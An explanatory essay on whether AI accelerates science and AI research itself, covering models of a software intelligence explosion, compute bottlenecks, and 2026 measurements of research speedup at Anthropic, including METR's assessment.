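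Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more errors. They have collected mistakes in machine learning that affect more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A common mistake is training a model on data later used to test it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. They cite a review of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

Finally, they worry that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits. Better predictions alone would not have shown them that the planets go round the Sun.

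The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that progress has slowed. By one measure, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its sources, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AlphaFold does not qualify. They also say the decline in progress relative to money and people is much clearer than any decline in progress overall. Even if papers multiplied while progress stayed level, the extra papers need not be the cause, because each new finding may have become harder to make, as improvements to computer chips did. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that growing difficulty explains much, because new tools keep opening fields with easier questions.

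AlphaFold is a strong counterexample to the idea that AI mainly directs researchers towards familiar topics. Hill and Stein found that basic research shifted towards proteins that had lacked a known structure. The mathematical results of 2026 are a stronger counterexample, and it would be strange to describe them as more output without progress, because AI settled questions that had been open for decades and many of the proofs passed a computer check.

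In both fields, researchers had a good way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lean could check the proofs, and blind tests had shown how far to trust predicted structures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing where a result's value depends on busy people reading it carefully, or on data and code that authors rarely share. They do not think a slowdown is inevitable, and they point to projects that use AI to find errors in published papers.

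### Electric motors and factories

Even a good tool with reliable checks may bring little until people reorganise their work around it. The economic historian Paul David argued this in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but according to History News Network's summary of David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

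A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine through belts and shafts, so builders stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit it. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole shift from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that higher output from the same labour and equipment mattered more than energy savings.

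David, quoted in Faster, Please!, attributes the delay to old factories that still worked and so were not profitable to replace. Electric motors and lighting reached half of their potential use only in the 1920s. In that decade, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. This slope change came about forty years after the first power stations, and no sudden improvement in the motor caused it.

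In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman sees a similar pattern in AI and doubts forecasts like that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. But forty years is a poor guide to the delay in research. A scientist can start using an AI model without replacing a building, and in the Kinect study the gap in output opened within a year of the sensor's release. Mathematicians needed little more than computers to use better models, but biologists depend on laboratories, animal facilities and clinical trials that were set up to test ideas that arrived more slowly and will take longer to change.

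## AI systems that improve AI research

AI research takes place mostly on computers and needs no animal facilities or clinical trials. Its product, a better AI system, can do part of the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the effective workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds AI systems that add to it further. A software-driven intelligence explosion would occur if software advances alone kept speeding up this loop, with no extra computing hardware or human staff.

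Other technologies also help to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, but still do much of the work themselves. If the design software does a fifth of the work, by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast software would speed up the project by only 25%. Software that did 95% of the work could speed it up by up to 20-fold. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ from other technologies because AI systems are taking over a growing share of the tasks in AI research. Each round of improvement is also quicker, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while using a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build.

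Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If AI systems matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

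### The law of motion

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The usual model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

*A* is the quality of AI software, or how much it can accomplish on a fixed amount of hardware, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. *R* is the research effort at a given time, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

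The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up improvement. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort gives only 1.4 times the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort always improves software by the same percentage. At β = 1, it always adds the same absolute amount, so each further 1% gain takes more effort than the last.

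Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = k·A for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = δ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As software improves, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant exponential rate if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

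Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each doubling is about 13% shorter than the last if r = 1.2, and about 15% longer if r = 0.8. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
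| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. A modest difference in *r* changes the time this takes from ten years to three.

The speed depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets λ, rather than β, at 1. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last at r = 1.2 and 19% more at r = 0.8. Slowing progress can still be fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

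### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI systems do all the research. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought reports that the typical class of computer algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of 4, though Forethought warns that this estimate rests on questionable assumptions. Its other estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

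In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill made estimates closer to modern AI. They measured software by how much computing a model needs to reach a given performance, and research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

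| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields, with hardware still growing | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | The same, adjusted for fixed hardware | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI software | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

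All three central estimates in the table are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend below 1. Paper counts are also a weak measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind them. If the missing work grew more slowly than the work counted, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so *r* is roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

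### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from the three subfields to make a forecast. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, their figure for recent gains in training efficiency from software alone. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

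The forecast begins when AI systems do all the research, and it assumes that *r* stays the same and nothing else gets in the way. It isn't independent support for Forethought's argument, since Eth and Davidson are among the 22 authors. The λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust only the ratio of the two exponents. Keeping that ratio but setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, so the forecast depends much more on whether *r* is above 1 than on the value of λ.

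Chan and colleagues give reasons why it might not be. The historical data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. With fixed hardware, researchers might find fewer such improvements. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

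### Capability and efficiency

The basic model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing.

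An explosion needs both. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes unlimited in supply. People then have to do the remaining 10%, and research capacity can't rise above a ceiling:

ceiling = human staff ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If no task can substitute for another, σ is 0 and the ceiling is ten times what the staff could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. The ceiling is about 370 times at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. Either way, progress eventually slows unless AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

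Making AI more capable without making it more efficient fails to produce a sudden jump for a different reason. If a company's computers can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 people, its total capacity can't exceed 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do, because all those tasks share the same computing.

Tadepalli derives a separate return for each. If *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The returns are:

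efficiency return = λη ÷ β

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

Both must be above 1 for an explosion, and the smaller one sets the long-run pace.

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, but Tadepalli shows that each return equals a ratio of growth rates. He puts annual growth at 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

He measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The capability return comes to 3.45.

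In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% reflects how he chose the ranges, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

The capability figure is based on little data. Tadepalli estimated how research work is spread across long tasks using just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Lowering the cutoff to one hour reduces the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead, so that no task can substitute for another, reduces it to 1.35.

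Efficiency is a more immediate concern because its return is close to 1 and was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. That return is based on four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.15 for research inputs, which counts computing for experiments as well as staff, also lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80.

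### How strong the loop is now

An observer can also ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of software growth

AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing if the product of three quantities were above 1: the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point of AI capability, the return to research, and the points gained per proportional improvement in software efficiency. Capability is measured in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The return to research is set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A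 1% improvement in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the third quantity is about 6.5 (0.065 divided by 0.01). With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. They stress that the data are weak, but they find that the gain has been rising. It would have to grow by about two-thirds to reach the threshold, which in their model could happen well before AI does all the research.

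### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually need to train models to find out whether a new idea works. If the amount of hardware stayed fixed, millions of AI systems doing research would have to share the computers that now run experiments for thousands of people. How much they sped up research would depend on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing with the CES function. They checked how the mix of the two changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as computing became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024.

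In the first version, the input is the total amount of research computing. The elasticity is estimated at 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. An explosion then requires only that *r* be above 1.

Their second version counts experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that each experiment costs more than before, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a zero elasticity would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all. Research effort would then hit a ceiling, and an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because even a constant human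 staff could then set off an explosion.

Both results rest on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments never changes in the second version, and they warn that its result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of the computing for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

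The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it moves the elasticity below the threshold of 1.

At an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of exactly 1, each addition of labour helps, but less than the last. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, every estimate of *r* should be cut to a third of its value. Their highest central estimate would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, too low for an explosion.

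### What a ceiling would allow

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a mild bottleneck, with the CES exponent ρ at −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83). If labour and computing have equal weights and labour becomes unlimited, the labour term in the formula vanishes and output rises to 0.5^(1/ρ) times its old level. At ρ = −0.2 that is 2⁵, or 32, which matches the post's figure of about 30.

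| ρ | Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Small changes in ρ greatly change the ceiling. No study of AI research has measured ρ precisely enough to distinguish −0.1 from −0.4, so the factor of 30 is a possibility rather than a forecast.

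A ceiling of 32 would still allow a burst of progress. Suppose λ and β are both 1, software has been doubling every 4.5 months, and research effort suddenly rises 32-fold. Software would then improve 32-fold in about six months, compared with almost two years at the old pace. But each further percentage gain would take more effort, so the growth rate would fall back to its original level by the end of the six months.

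Some historical evidence suggests that total computing does not set a low ceiling on AI research progress. For years, AI companies have increased their computing much faster than their staff. If computing and staff were strong complements, a shortage of people should already have made much of the extra computing useless. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, because the size of training runs has grown along with the computing available for research.

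Forethought offers several ways around the limit. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, remove errors before running them, and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. But Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software doesn't help if experiments must stay close to the size of the largest training runs. Companies would use the same efficiency gains to train better models, and the experiments would have to grow to match.

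The dispute therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports evidence that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and test. Predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is probably easier than discovering a method that works only at that scale.

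Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Testing ideas at full scale would cost as much as a frontier training run, so few organisations could do it.

### Training time, data and the remaining tasks

The basic model doesn't account for the time that some work takes even with enough computers. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can last three months or more. If each new generation of AI required a run that long, a larger workforce couldn't make the loop much faster. Ho and Whitfill likewise argue that even infinitely many top AI researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes.

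Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took three months and each later run took a quarter less time than the one before, any number of generations would fit into 12 months. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Nobody has shown how far either approach can go, but Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion, not prevent it.

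Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, AI companies increasingly get around this by training models on the models' own successful attempts. This should also work for parts of AI research, since an AI system can change some training code and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking each attempt would require waiting for laboratory results.

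The last source of friction is tasks that AI can't yet do. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation in both software and hardware could trigger an explosion despite these tasks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain difficult.

Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven automation could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. By Amdahl's law, training as a whole can then become at most twice as efficient. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a processor's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

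AI could also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would probably extend to mathematics and programming, because success is easy to check there too. But much of the economy might change little, and measures of AI research alone would then be a misleading guide to how fast AI's wider effects were growing.

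### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing limits came up in 11 interviews and data limits in five.

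Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming and then takes on more of the research, but they disagreed about what happens next. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants thought that company staff knew more because they saw progress firsthand. Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have a reason to impress investors.

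Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected deciding to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this view, since AI systems found new methods for problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But mathematicians had already chosen those problems and a computer could check many of the answers, advantages that an AI system lacks when it picks a research direction.

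The interviews can't show how common each opinion is, because Field and colleagues chose many of the 182 people they invited for their work on related subjects, and 14% agreed to be interviewed. The split between companies and universities is also not absolute, since Chan's co-authors in calling for urgent preparation include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

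Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it now rarely completes, but not intelligent enough to transform any particular field. In software, AI would write code and find bugs far better than people but would still face largely the same constraints. Mathematics has already changed more than this view suggests. Lambert's point about constraints is harder to dismiss, because a better programmer still has to wait for a training run to finish.

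### Acceleration without a discontinuity

In all these models, an explosion is a continuous acceleration. Research effort determines how fast software improves, so a sudden increase in effort makes the curve steeper without lifting it to a new level. If a company switched on a million AI researchers overnight, its software would be only slightly better the next morning. Forethought says explicitly that its argument doesn't depend on sudden leaps in capability.

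In the forecast of a tenfold pace, software doubles nine times in the first 17 months. That would have taken about 40 months at the old pace, so software is then about two years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls a jump a substantial discontinuity only if it adds at least ten years of extra progress at once. To get ten years ahead on this path, even gradually, software would have to double about 31 times, or improve roughly two-billion-fold. The equation reaches that point less than two months after the first 17, but only because it contains no physical limits. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 as real systems approach such limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

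People outside the company could still see a jump. If progress were ten times as fast as today and the company released a model every three months, each release would contain about 30 months of progress at today's pace. Within a few weeks, an AI system could also go from almost always failing at a task with many steps to usually succeeding, while the underlying software improved smoothly.

A true discontinuity in the software itself would also require a single discovery to bring years of progress at once. At the current doubling time of 4.5 months, a ten-year leap would require one idea that made software about 100 million times better. Smaller leaps have some precedent. Forethought cites an analysis of techniques applied after a model's main training, in which a single innovation often improved efficiency in a particular area more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. At the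 current pace, a fivefold gain equals about ten months of progress and a hundredfold gain about two and a half years.

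## What measurements inside AI companies show

A company can end a year equally far ahead through either one large improvement or a lasting rise in its pace of progress. To tell which happened, an observer has to know how the capabilities of the company's models changed during the year, including models it never released publicly. In 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators study part of that record, and it has also published figures about its own work.

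### What each pattern would look like

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index. In a discontinuity, one new model scores far above the trend, and later models again gain 15 points a year from that higher level. In an acceleration, no single model stands out, but the yearly gain increases, for instance to 29 points. If AI merely assists the staff, they write more code and run more experiments, but the index keeps rising at the old rate.

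| Months since the change began | Assistance only | One jump of 14 points in month 6 | Acceleration to 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 29 |
| 24 | 30 | 44 | 58 |

The jump and the acceleration give the same score after twelve months, so only earlier or later models can separate them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly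 Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. The team did not ask for or receive access to those models.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

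METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

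### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

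Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

The estimate depends just as much on the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph on LessWrong, shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 15 points, but only 1.4 times a rate of 21.

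METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase would bring the pace due to AI to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

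The 80% applies only to October 2026. For late 2025, METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and the staff as a whole did not agree on how much came from AI.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

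Some forecasters had expected much less. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, partly because six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup.

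### Anthropic's figures for its own work

Unlike AECI, which tracks what the models can do, most of what Anthropic publishes about its research tracks how much its staff and models produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged into the company's shared code stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the merged code.

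| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Speedup a model achieves on a fixed piece of training code | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| R&D work completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

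The two figures for code fit together only if Claude writes well above 80% of it. If output per engineer rose eightfold and people still wrote a fifth of the code, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before AI, which is hard to believe.

The training-code test gives every model the same program and measures how much faster the model can make it run. This makes models easy to compare, but a 52-fold gain on the test doesn't mean Anthropic's training runs became 52 times faster. Engineers have already tuned the code they use for real runs, so it has less room for improvement. Researchers also still have to decide which model to train and on what data.

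The rise from 1% to 26% bears more directly on whether AI can do research without much help. However, it covers only five months, and tasks that need little supervision may also matter little. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's data on levels of automation far beyond the short period it covers, and estimated that by late 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

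Anthropic published its figures on code and coding tasks days after it filed to sell shares to the public, and no outside auditor has checked them. AI use has also risen at OpenAI, where the 90th-percentile researcher's daily spending on AI doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026, according to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph. Spending measures how much researchers use the tools, and it could double without any increase in what they discover.

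### How well people judge their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had increased their own output by a median of 4 times. By October, the average estimate was about 12 times in informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji.

METR has experimental evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025, it ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took about 20% longer on average when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed that AI had shortened them by about 20%.

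The trial is a poor guide to how useful current tools are. The developers who took part used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and inexperience with AI explains part of their misjudgement. By the time METR wanted to measure newer tools, so many developers preferred to work with AI that it could not run a comparable trial. Participants in a later METR survey said AI made them about twice as productive, but this is again a self-report.

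In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having its staff work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

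The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the October answer from 12 to 8, which is still a huge gain, but the error may have changed since the trial. People may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Each experiment still needs computing time, and many will produce nothing useful.

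Automatic scoring can also overstate AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* describe a test using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatically checked answers. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed.

### From eight times the code to research output

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what it might mean for research in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), a note that gives his own opinion and from which some colleagues dissent. He used the same type of production function that economists apply to labour and computing, with code and all other research work as the two inputs:

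U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is the researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher work three times as fast at everything. β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *g* is how much faster AI makes coding. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work, such as thinking, reading and planning. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

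Anthropic did not publish *g*. It published the rise in code output, *M*, which also depends on how much time people now spend on coding. Kwa linked the two:

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

With β = 0.5 and σ = 2, the first equation becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5 and the second M = g² ÷ U. If AI makes coding 4.8 times as fast, then U = 2.9 and M is about 8, which matches the figure Anthropic reported. Researchers then spend 83% of their time on coding instead of 50%, because coding has become a better use of their time. Faster coding and the extra time spent on it together produce about eight times as much code, but only 2.9 times as much research.

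| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour, *g* | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 1, the formula reduces to U = M^β, which is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If σ were 0, code output could at most double, because other work would hold everything else back. The eightfold rise in code output therefore rules out σ = 0.

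The uplift hardly changes from row to row, partly because Anthropic's *M* of 8 happens to be close to the value at which small changes in σ around 1 have no effect. For σ near 1, the effect of changing σ is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. The choice of β has a much larger effect. If coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, the σ = 1 estimate falls to 1.9, and if it took 70%, the estimate rises to 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

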